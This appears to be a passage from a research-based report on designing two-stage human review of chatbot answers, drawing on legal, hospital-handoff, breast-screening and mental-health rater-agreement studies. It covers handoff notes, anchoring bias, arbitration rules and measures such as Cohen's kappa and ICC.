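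In the proper check Patrice describes, a junior lawyer prints out every case and compares it with the brief line by line, and then a more senior lawyer does the same. A reviewer could instead skim the citations to see that they look right. Either check can appear in a file as "citations reviewed", and the partner who signs the motion can't tell which one was done. The handoff therefore has to record how the reviewer checked, for example "opened all 30 cases and compared the quotations". Similarly, a nurse can write "looked up both drugs in the interaction database" instead of ticking a box.

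### Two judges' drafts that skipped the check

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings that had not gone through the usual checks. That October, both explained what had happened in letters to the head of the courts' administrative office, who forwarded the letters to Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT to research a securities case. The intern told nobody and broke the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. Draft opinions in the judge's office normally go through several levels of review, but on June 30 the court published an early draft in this case before any of that review. Defence lawyers wrote to the court about it 22 days later. According to Grassley (2025), they objected to quotations they said their clients had never uttered, quotations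 attributed to the wrong decisions and misreported outcomes of other cases.

Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case file. An early draft of a temporary restraining order went onto the public record on July 20 without the usual review. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

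The letters share several sentences almost word for word, including the one about a draft that should never have been docketed, so they may not be fully independent accounts. Neither says who posted the draft or why nothing stopped them.

An "AI-assisted" label might have made a reviewer more careful, but in this case no reviewer had the text. The direct remedy is a system that blocks publication until an approval is recorded. For a chatbot, the release button would stay inactive until both reviewers had entered a verdict, and no timer could override this requirement.

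Neither judge described such a lock. Neals put his ban on AI in writing and added to his review process. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently before it reaches him, and requires staff to print all the cited cases and attach them to the final draft. Most of these changes strengthen a review that both drafts had bypassed. Wingate's attachments may do more, because a draft without them is visibly unfinished, and anyone who receives them can check a quotation without searching for the case. A nurse could do something similar by attaching the database entry for the two drugs.

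The courts' own interim rules from July 2025 recommend that staff independently verify everything AI produces, but only that they consider whether to disclose its use and to whom, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). In a handoff, the person receiving the work has the greatest need to know that AI was used.

A handoff can also leave no time for a check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a lawyer in a Delaware case accepted responsibility for the errors in a brief that cited invented authorities, but said he had received it at the last minute.

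### The I-PASS study

The best evidence that a structured handoff prevents harm comes from hospitals, where doctors pass their patients to a colleague at the end of each shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a method called I-PASS in nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for the five things that a handoff should contain:

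- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what brought the patient in, what has happened since and what the plan is.
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor repeats the main points back.

Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the method and then recorded errors again over the same six months of the following year. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play, senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals promoted the method with posters and a logo. Research nurses looked for errors in patients' records, incident reports and staff surveys. Two doctors then classified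 each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change.

The researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions. Errors of all kinds fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | Yes |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | No |
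| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | No |

The last row works as a rough control. Better handoffs shouldn't affect unpreventable harm, and they didn't, which makes it less likely that the other rows improved because the hospitals were seeing healthier patients or recording less. Handoffs also improved on every element the researchers measured, and spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4.

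The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes over the same 18 months could explain part of the result. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in. The two doctors who classified incidents agreed only 70% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, a drop so complete that it may partly reflect a change in how people recorded or classified them. At one hospital, errors fell from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions, while three others showed no clear change although their handoffs had improved. The researchers can't say which parts of the programme mattered, so an organisation that copies the five headings without the training and feedback is copying only part of what they tested.

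Medication errors, the largest category and the closest to the spironolactone case, barely changed. Prescribing a wrong dose is often one person's mistake, and a better conversation at the end of the shift may come too late to prevent it. For chatbot review, the study supports the idea that a good handoff prevents misunderstandings between reviewers. It gives much less reason to expect a handoff to catch a drug error that neither reviewer has noticed.

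Later studies mostly confirm that the method improves handoffs, but they provide less evidence about patient outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine elements were still notably better 18 months after the change. They found no significant difference in readmissions, urinary infections or blood clots, although these have many causes besides handoffs. In *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, every element improved. *Evaluation of a Standard Handover Tool at a Pediatric Tertiary Care Unit*, from Oman, reports 95% overall satisfaction among staff, which is weaker evidence. It also misquotes the original result as a fall to 23% instead of by 23%.

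The method's most evident weakness is the difficulty of keeping people to the format, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. It cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. That is encouraging for chatbot review, which already runs on software that can require a completed form. *OrthoPass* notes that surgical versions have been adopted slowly, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* points out that the clear successes were with residents, so it is less certain that more experienced doctors will keep using the method. The same doubt may apply to specialist reviewers, who are more like experienced doctors than residents.

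### A handoff note for the spironolactone reply

This invented example shows how the five elements might look if the nurse had chosen "cannot judge" and sent the reply up.

| Element | Note |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | She reports no palpitations, weakness or fainting. She plans to take the first antibiotic tablet tonight. |
| Patient summary | Takes spironolactone for heart failure. A walk-in clinic prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a bladder infection. She asks if she can take both. Kidney function and other medicines unknown. The chatbot wrote the whole reply and I changed nothing. Conversation and model version attached. |
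| Action list | Can she take these two drugs together? The reply is on hold until you decide. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | I checked for missing emergency advice and for instructions to stop or change a medicine. I did not check how the drugs interact. If you can't answer by 6 p.m., I will tell her to speak to the prescriber before the first dose. |
| Synthesis by receiver | Pharmacologist: "You need a decision on the combination before tonight. I'm checking it now, and the reply is mine until it goes out." |

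Doctors in the I-PASS study handed over in person as well as in writing, so the receiver could repeat the main points and ask questions immediately. A pharmacologist working through a queue would have to write the last line, and the nurse would have to be available to read it. The line is still useful because it shows that someone has taken the case. In *Lacey*, a one-line reply to Copeland's email ("I'm using your cases as they stand, already checked by you") might have exposed the mistake within a day.

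### What the note costs

Spoken handoffs at the pace of the I-PASS study would be far too slow for reviewing a chatbot's answers. At 2.5 minutes each, the 575 answers that the nurse flags in the worked example would take 24 hours to hand over, about five times as long as the pharmacologist spends reading them. A written note that takes the nurse 20 seconds would add about 3 hours in a funnel, but 52 hours in a gate, where the nurse hands over 9,425 answers. Software can attach the conversation and the model version automatically, so the nurse would need to write only the question, the doubts and what remains unchecked. A gate could also require a note only when the nurse has left something unchecked.

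Reviewers may then protect themselves by marking everything. If managers blame a nurse for one missed drug interaction, she has good reason to write "drugs not checked" on every answer that mentions a tablet, and the pharmacologist can't tell from the marks which answers most need checking.

A note can also bias its reader. A nurse who writes "looks fine to me, please confirm" primes the pharmacologist, much as the Sydney nurses primed each other, which makes their two reviews less independent. The nurse could instead ask "Can she take these two drugs together?", which makes the same request without suggesting an answer.

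Even a neutral question draws the second reviewer's attention away from the rest of the output. If a nurse asks about a drug interaction, a pharmacologist could go straight to it, rule on the potassium, and leave in the risky advice to drink plenty of water.

One way to limit this is to split the note. The pharmacologist would first read the conversation, the reply and the deadline and record a verdict, then read the nurse's question and doubts and revise the verdict if necessary. No study has tested this order for AI outputs, and it loses part of the benefit, since the nurse's doubts no longer guide the first reading. It seems worth the extra time in a funnel, where only a few hundred answers reach the pharmacologist. In a gate, where the pharmacologist has thousands of mostly harmless answers to review, knowing which ones nobody has checked for drug interactions is probably more useful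 than reading each one before seeing the nurse's comments.

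## How the specialist assesses, and what happens when reviewers disagree

A pharmacologist who opens a case from the nurse can ask whether the woman may take both drugs, or only whether the nurse handled the reply correctly, given the list of dangers that nurses work from. Checking the nurse's work is quicker, so if the organisation doesn't specify which question to answer, pharmacologists will often answer the second.

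### Judging the answer or judging the verdict

Specialists who rule on verdicts can review much more material. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions in cancer care. A program that used no AI compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partial or incorrect. Most reference answers came from American guidelines on 69 types of cancer, more than any one oncologist is an expert in, and the rest came from published case reports on colorectal cancer.

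Two oncologists checked the program's marks on a sample of 225 answers. They saw the patient's details, the reference answer, the model's answer and the mark. The researchers told them not to reassess the reference answer. They could agree with the mark, replace it with one of the other two, or say they were unsure. They agreed with the program in 228 of 245 usable judgments, or 93%, including all nine "incorrect" marks. The researchers argue that any oncologist can do this outside their own subspecialty, because all oncologists learn to stage a cancer, choose a treatment pathway and notice missing information.

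The method can't detect a wrong reference answer. If the reference and the model recommended the same unsuitable drug, the program would mark the model correct and the oncologists, following their instructions, would agree. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by having two other oncologists audit 80 reference answers without seeing any model's output. Both judged the reference wrong in only 2 cases. But all 80 came from questions that no model had answered correctly, so the audit couldn't find cases where a model's answer matched a wrong reference. Only 3 of the 80 came from the case reports, which supplied a third of all the questions that no model had answered correctly.

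The 93% may also be too high, because the oncologists always saw the program's mark before giving their own.

Chatbot review has the same gap. The nurse who passed the spironolactone reply followed the list of dangers correctly, so a pharmacologist who checked only that would approve the pass. Checking nurses' verdicts is a good way to measure how well they apply their instructions, but someone has to answer the patient's question before release.

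### Whether the specialist should see the first verdict

In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), Joann Elmore and colleagues tested how much an earlier diagnosis influences an expert. They asked 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease under the microscope, to grade 18 biopsies each on a five-step scale from harmless to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, the same doctors graded the same biopsies again. For a random subset of the biopsies, they also saw another dermatopathologist's real diagnosis, which was always either more or less severe than their own first grade.

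Doctors who saw an earlier diagnosis more severe than their own were 1.52 times as likely to raise their grade as doctors who saw none, and those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to lower it. The effect was similar among doctors who had said that earlier diagnoses didn't influence them at all, and it moved some from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Most of the doctors preferred to see the earlier diagnosis, but the researchers recommend hiding it when the aim is an independent opinion, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). The trial probably overstates how often this causes harm, because every diagnosis shown contradicted the doctor's own.

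The effect looks smaller in routine breast screening. In England's National Health Service (NHS), two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1.1 million women to compare centres whose software hid the first reader's opinion with centres whose software showed it. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had cleared her, hiding the opinion made no difference.

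That is mildly reassuring for a gate, where the pharmacologist sees only answers the nurse has passed. But screening readers already expect almost every woman to be healthy, so they learn little from a colleague's "clear". The influence matters more where recalls that both readers agree on skip arbitration, because a second reader who goes along with the first also removes the final check.

After arbitration, centres that hid the opinion recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. First readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, though they had no earlier opinion to see, so the centres differed in other ways too. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch programme without arbitration, where hiding the opinion seemed to matter more. Blind double reading there caught 83% of cancers, against 76% for non-blind double reading, but led to more biopsies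 of harmless tissue.

Seniority also affects how much reviewers defer. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) studied 83,265 examinations in north-east Scotland, where second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. This suggests that a pharmacologist reviewing after a nurse would defer less than a nurse reviewing after a pharmacologist, which is a reason to keep the specialist second.

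The specialist can know who wrote the text without seeing the verdict. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed second readers marks that either a radiologist or an AI had made on mammograms, and told them the source for a random half of the cases. The readers could accept, dismiss or add marks. Their correction rate was 19.1% when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't, and they overturned a wrong AI opinion about twice as readily as a wrong human one.

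Many errors remained even with visible marks. The second reader caught the cancer in 20 of the 52 cases where the first reader missed it. If the two readers' mistakes had been independent, a radiologist as good as the study's human first readers would have caught about 44, though some of those cancers were probably hard for anyone to see.

In a strict gate or funnel, the first reviewer's verdict can't be hidden from the specialist, because the case's arrival reveals it. A funnel can avoid this by mixing its random sample of unflagged answers into the pharmacologist's queue without labels. A sample as large as the flagged pile would double the four and a half hours of review in the worked example, but the pharmacologist could no longer assume that the nurse had flagged every answer.

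### Approving, correcting, returning and overruling

When the pharmacologist approves a reply, it goes out unchanged. Correcting a flawed reply is often better than blocking it, but then nobody has checked the new wording, and experts make mistakes too. In Google's simulation with AMIE, the overseeing doctors' edits made the list of diagnoses worse more often than better. The nurse could reread corrected replies against the list of dangers, which takes about a minute per reply.

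Returning a case is the right choice when the answer depends on a fact nobody has, such as how well the woman's kidneys work. It also delays the answer, so the pharmacologist should say who will ask her and by when.

Overruling the nurse is riskier in a funnel, where it releases a reply someone thought dangerous, than in a gate, where it stops one that might be harmless. So an organisation could reasonably require a written reason for releasing a flagged reply but not for stopping an unflagged one.

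### Arbitration in NHS breast screening

Two studies published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026 show that a final decision can overrule a correct warning. Both used a Google AI system that reads mammograms, and Google staff co-wrote both. British screening services are short of radiologists and hope such a system could replace one of the two readers.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the AI on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services and followed their records for 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women who turned out to have cancer in that time, compared with 43.7% for the original first reader. It cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first reader. Both detection rates look low because they count interval cancers, which cause symptoms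 between screenings, and next-round cancers, which doctors find at the next screening three years later. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested whether arbitrators would uphold those early warnings. They took mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, of which 45,602 were usable. One arm used the two original human readers' decisions, and in the other the AI replaced the second reader. Under its usual rules, one centre arbitrated only disagreements and the other arbitrated every recall. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, settled the 8,732 cases. They looked at the images before they saw the earlier opinions and the AI's marks.

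In this table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader recalled her.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers recalled | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Interval cancers recalled | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers recalled | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

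After arbitration the two arms performed about equally well, which the study was designed to show. More cases went to arbitration in the AI arm (5,283 against 3,449), and the increase was much steeper at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, where the rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. The researchers still estimated that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

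However, arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. The pairs overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The pairs also overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had wrongly flagged, or 74%. They removed about 25 false alarms for each correct warning they rejected, and Warren and colleagues reasonably say that the arbitrators did a very good job of a hard task.

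The AI had flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers, about 105 women in all, and the arbitrating pairs overruled it on 80 of them (76%). They overruled its false alarms at almost the same rate, which suggests that they could barely tell the early cancers it flagged from its mistakes. By contrast, they overruled it on only 13 of the roughly 330 cancers that the original screening had found.

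The arbitrators often had good reasons. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 20 it had marked the cancer but also something harmless. About three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI doesn't compare images over time, and an area that hasn't changed in three years looks harmless to a radiologist. The AI also gave no reasons or confidence scores, and only one of the 22 readers had used AI before.

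In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the studies, Xi and Golden (2026) call for work on building experts' trust and explaining the AI's results. Better explanations seem more likely to help, because arbitrators who simply trusted the AI more would also recall more healthy women.

Panels without AI discard correct warnings too. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme. Radiologists had noticed something and discussed it at a consensus conference in 26.1% of the cases, but had investigated only 13.5% further. Those tests found no cancer, so even a panel that heeds every correct warning won't always find the disease.

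The verdict also depends on who sits on the panel. In the arm with two human readers, Warren and colleagues had pairs of reviewers reconsider cancers that the NHS had found at screening. The pairs saw the same images and opinions but cleared about 26 of 352. Some of their paperwork didn't show where the original readers had seen a problem, which may explain some of these misses.

Everyone in these studies was a trained mammogram reader doing the same task, so the results don't show how a generalist followed by a specialist would perform. A pharmacologist who overrules a nurse usually knows more about the drugs, but the radiologists were overruling a system that sometimes detected cancers they couldn't see. The closest parallel in chatbot review is a nurse who notices something outside the pharmacologist's subject, such as signs that the patient is being abused.

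### Generalists and specialists reading the same biopsies

Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, came closer to testing a generalist followed by a specialist. They had 113 general pathologists and 74 dermatopathologists grade skin biopsies independently, and compared the grades with a consensus of three experienced pathologists. They then simulated second opinions by combining the readings. If two readings disagreed, they added a third and used the majority grade, or the middle grade if all three differed.

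| Who read the biopsy | Wrong grade | Too mild | Too severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 52.8% | 46.7% | 6.1% |
| Three generalists | 50.1% | 47.1% | 2.9% |
| Two generalists, then a specialist | 46.0% | 43.0% | 3.0% |
| A generalist, then two specialists | 40.7% | 37.4% | 3.3% |
| One specialist | 40.5% | 34.0% | 6.5% |
| Three specialists | 36.7% | 33.0% | 3.8% |

In every row with more than one reader, the last person reads only if the first two disagree. The error rates are high because the researchers deliberately chose many difficult biopsies.

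A generalist backed by two specialists made about as many errors as one specialist alone, but more of the team's errors were dangerous ones, where a serious lesion was graded too mild. The voting rule helps explain this, because if the generalist and one specialist both grade a melanoma too low, their grade stands and the other specialist never sees the case. A first reviewer's verdict can still be useful as a warning if it doesn't count as a vote.

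The simulation also supports the earlier arithmetic about funnels. When only biopsies that the first pathologist had called melanoma got a second opinion, the overall error rate didn't fall, and the share of grades that were too mild rose from 41.6% to between 43% and 45%. Getting a second opinion whenever the first pathologist wanted one covered 43% of readings and cut the error rate from 47.9% to 45.5%, almost as low as the 44.8% reached with second opinions on every biopsy. However, these first readers were pathologists judging their own uncertainty, and a nurse may not feel doubt about a drug interaction.

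### What each way of settling a dispute costs

Screening services settle disagreements differently. Of the 46 English centres in the trial that Cooper and colleagues used, 13 sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 to a group. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021), in *Breast screening reporting and arbitration*, also found variation among 49 British units, and recommended blind double reading.

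To compare the rules using the worked example, suppose that the nurse and the pharmacologist each read all 10,000 answers without seeing the other's verdict, and that a third reader is as accurate as the pharmacologist. Suppose also, as before, that everyone's mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Unsafe answers released | Safe answers blocked | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist decides | 10 | 198 | 0 |
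| The more cautious verdict wins | 2 | 683 | 0 |
| A third reader decides | 5 | 23 | 699 |

If the specialist always decides, the nurse's 147 hours of reading affect the result only when the nurse's notes change the specialist's mind. This rule makes sense when the reviewers disagree about how two drugs interact, but less sense when the nurse has spotted missing emergency advice, because the pharmacologist isn't more expert about that.

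Letting the more cautious verdict win gives the same result as the gate, with the fewest unsafe releases and the most harmless answers blocked. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that adding a second reader in a Dutch screening region raised recalls from 3.0% to 3.6% of women and detected cancers from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000, or seven or eight extra recalls for each extra cancer. In the NHS study, recalling every woman flagged by either the human reader or the AI would have brought back about 3,860 more healthy women than arbitration did and about 117 more women with cancer, or 33 healthy women for each one with cancer. The number of false alarms the rule adds for each extra problem it catches can therefore differ greatly between pairs of reviewers.

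A third reader looks like the best compromise, at about five and a half hours of extra work. But this reader sees only the cases that divided the first two, and so is unlikely to be as accurate on them as usual. If the third reader dismissed three quarters of the correct warnings, as the NHS arbitrators did with early cancers, about 22 unsafe answers would go out, more than twice as many as with the pharmacologist alone.

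Panel members can pool different kinds of knowledge and ask each other questions, but a panel takes the most time. If each case took five times as long as an ordinary reading, 699 cases would take 27 hours, though that estimate may be too pessimistic. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI sent 1,345 extra cases to senior readers, who dealt with about 90% of them at least as fast as a routine examination. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, or about one cancer per 122 extra readings. In a simulation, a stricter AI threshold cut the extra cases to 896 and missed only one of the 11 cancers.

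An organisation can also use the cautious rule temporarily, by holding a disputed reply until someone settles the disagreement. The fallback message in the nurse's handoff note, which says to speak to the prescriber before the first dose, can go out in the meantime because it is safe whichever reviewer is right.

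## Whether the two reviewers apply the same standard

Some disputes between a nurse and a pharmacologist arise because they mean different things by "safe", not because either has misread the answer. The nurse may mean that nothing in the answer would put someone in an ambulance tonight. The pharmacologist may mean that a patient who follows it for a month will not be harmed, even by what it leaves out.

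### What reviewers mean by "safe"

Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a public-service chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules in it are accurate. Another agrees on the facts but fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late.

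Experience also changes the standard, though not always in the same direction. Chiu, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations*, gave three specialists and three trainees the same written definitions and the same 160 chatbot answers about real hospital patients. The specialists chose "harmless" in about 55% of their ratings and the trainees in about 11% (27.7% and 5.6% of all 960 ratings). The researchers suspect that the specialists overlooked errors, but the trainees may have been too cautious, and the study had no agreed correct ratings to settle the question. Part of the gap may also come from where each group drew the line between "harmless" and the next rating, "minimally harmful".

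In a study closer to the spironolactone case, the specialist was the strictest. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had three doctors check ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about medicines. A first-year resident found factual errors in 45.7% of them, a resident with four years' experience in 32.9%, and a clinical pharmacologist with 23 years' experience in 55.7%. The model was old, and with only one doctor at each level, the differences may come from the individuals rather than their experience. Still, an organisation has to measure whether its specialist is stricter or more lenient than its generalist, because it can't assume either.

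### Measuring agreement

When unsafe answers are rare, the share of answers on which two reviewers give the same verdict is a misleading measure of whether they apply the same standard. Suppose the nurse and the pharmacologist each read the same 10,000 answers, each flag 5% of them, and agree on 95%. Each reviewer has flagged 500 answers, but they have both flagged only 250 of the same ones.

| | Pharmacologist flags | Pharmacologist passes |
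|---|---|---|
| Nurse flags | 250 | 250 |
| Nurse passes | 250 | 9,250 |

Each reviewer flags only half of the answers the other flags. They would agree on 90% of answers even if they never flagged the same one, because both pass nearly everything.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. If each reviewer flagged 5% of answers at random, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and both pass 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so chance agreement would be 90.5%. With observed agreement of 95%, kappa is then (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

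A low kappa doesn't prove that reviewers have different standards, because kappa also depends on the material they review. In the earlier worked example, both reviewers mean the same thing by "unsafe", and their mistakes are independent. If they both read all 10,000 answers, the nurse flags 575, the pharmacologist flags 288, and about 82 of those answers are flagged by both. They agree on 93% of the answers, but their kappa is only about 0.16, because 1 answer in 100 is unsafe and most of their flags are false alarms. On a test set in which half of the answers are unsafe, the same two reviewers would have a kappa of about 0.67.

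Because kappa falls when one label dominates, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two reviewers who each flag 5%, AC1 is about 0.94, twice their kappa, so either figure alone could mislead. The four counts in the table are more useful, and the number of shared flags matters most for safety.

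Reviewers often give scores instead of verdicts, and the usual measure of agreement is then the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from the reviewers, for instance because one is consistently harsher than the others. At an ICC near 1, an answer gets much the same score whoever reads it, while near 0 the score depends mostly on the reader. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. Like kappa, the ICC also drops when the answers are all about equally good, because there is little real difference to detect.

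### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, measured how far experts agree on the safety of chatbot replies. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and heavy drinking, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered each message, giving 360 replies. Three psychiatrists scored every reply on eight five-point scales, two for harm and six for qualities such as correctness and empathy. They shared a written rubric that defined each score, and spent 90 minutes beforehand going through the scales and practising on examples.

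The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every measure. The ICC for a single psychiatrist's score ranged from 0.09, for how clearly a reply conveyed an AI's limits, to 0.30, for active listening. The ICCs for the two harm scales were 0.16 and 0.19.

The three psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to suicidal users than about most other categories. Their scores for these replies were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The paper names suicide and self-harm as the categories with the most disagreement, but in its figures disagreement was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The differences between categories are modest on a five-point scale.

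In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a consistent way of judging. The first began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone and was satisfied if it couldn't. The second cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. The third, who emphasised users' cultural background, pointed out that a chatbot has no information about who is reading, and wanted every reply to say that it came from an AI and not a professional. As a result, the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that the first had given a 4.

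Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies and that more training wouldn't reconcile them. The evidence for steady differences in judgment is strong, since a reviewer is very unlikely to give the same score 332 times by chance. But the rubric may also be part of the problem. On the boundaries scale, a 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 means a clear statement of the AI's role plus a recommendation to see a professional when needed. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly refers the user to a doctor fits neither. The third psychiatrist scored the missing disclaimer and the first scored the referral. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the referral would have let them agree on what the reply contained.

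A more basic problem is that the printed rubric defines a 5 on the harm scales as no foreseeable harm, while the paper's discussion treats high scores as more harm. The third psychiatrist gave the highest harm scores, averaging above 4.7. If the rubric is right, this psychiatrist, the strictest on boundaries, saw the least harm, which doesn't fit the paper's picture of one coherent outlook. Averages that high also leave little room for scores to differ between replies, which by itself would lower the ICC.

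### Six clinicians and 90 conversations

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an automated safety test from Spring Health, a mental health company. An AI model plays a user who may be suicidal, a chatbot responds, and a second AI model grades the conversation with a rubric. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians grade 90 such conversations with the same rubric to find out whether the AI grades could be trusted, as described in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*.

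The clinicians answered 30 specific items about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. Their answers determined whether each of five aspects of safety was rated as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The worst behaviour decided the rating, however many good responses the chatbot gave.

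Six clinicians took part, with three judging each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which people interpret much like kappa but which can handle more than two reviewers. All three clinicians chose the same category in three quarters of the judgments. When two of them differed, though, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is partly because of the worst-behaviour rule, under which two people who disagree about a single item can be at opposite ends of the scale.

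### What the contrast can show

The 0.77 and the psychiatrists' 0.09 to 0.30 are different statistics. Jafari and colleagues also calculated an alpha, which was 0.15 for all eight scales together, so the gap between the two alphas is even wider.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 3 psychiatrists, each scoring everything | 6 clinicians from one company, 3 per conversation |
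| Material | 360 single replies covering ten kinds of risk | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns about suicide risk |
| Task | Score how good or harmful a reply is | Say which listed behaviours occurred |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The contrast shows that experts can agree about chatbots and suicide, so poor agreement isn't inevitable on the most dangerous subjects. It doesn't show why these clinicians agreed, because the two studies differed in almost every way. Raters who see a whole conversation can tell whether the chatbot ever asked about suicide, while raters who see a single reply have to guess what would have come next. The VERA-MH ratings were also spread fairly evenly over the categories, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. Bentley and colleagues also acknowledge that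 clinicians at one company share habits and rules about risk. A cleaner test would have one group of clinicians rate the same conversations with both rubrics.

Other results suggest that the form of the question matters, though they don't isolate its effect. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, used seven yes-or-no questions about replies to users with psychosis, and two raters reached a kappa of 0.80. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbot replies were, with an ICC of 0.31.

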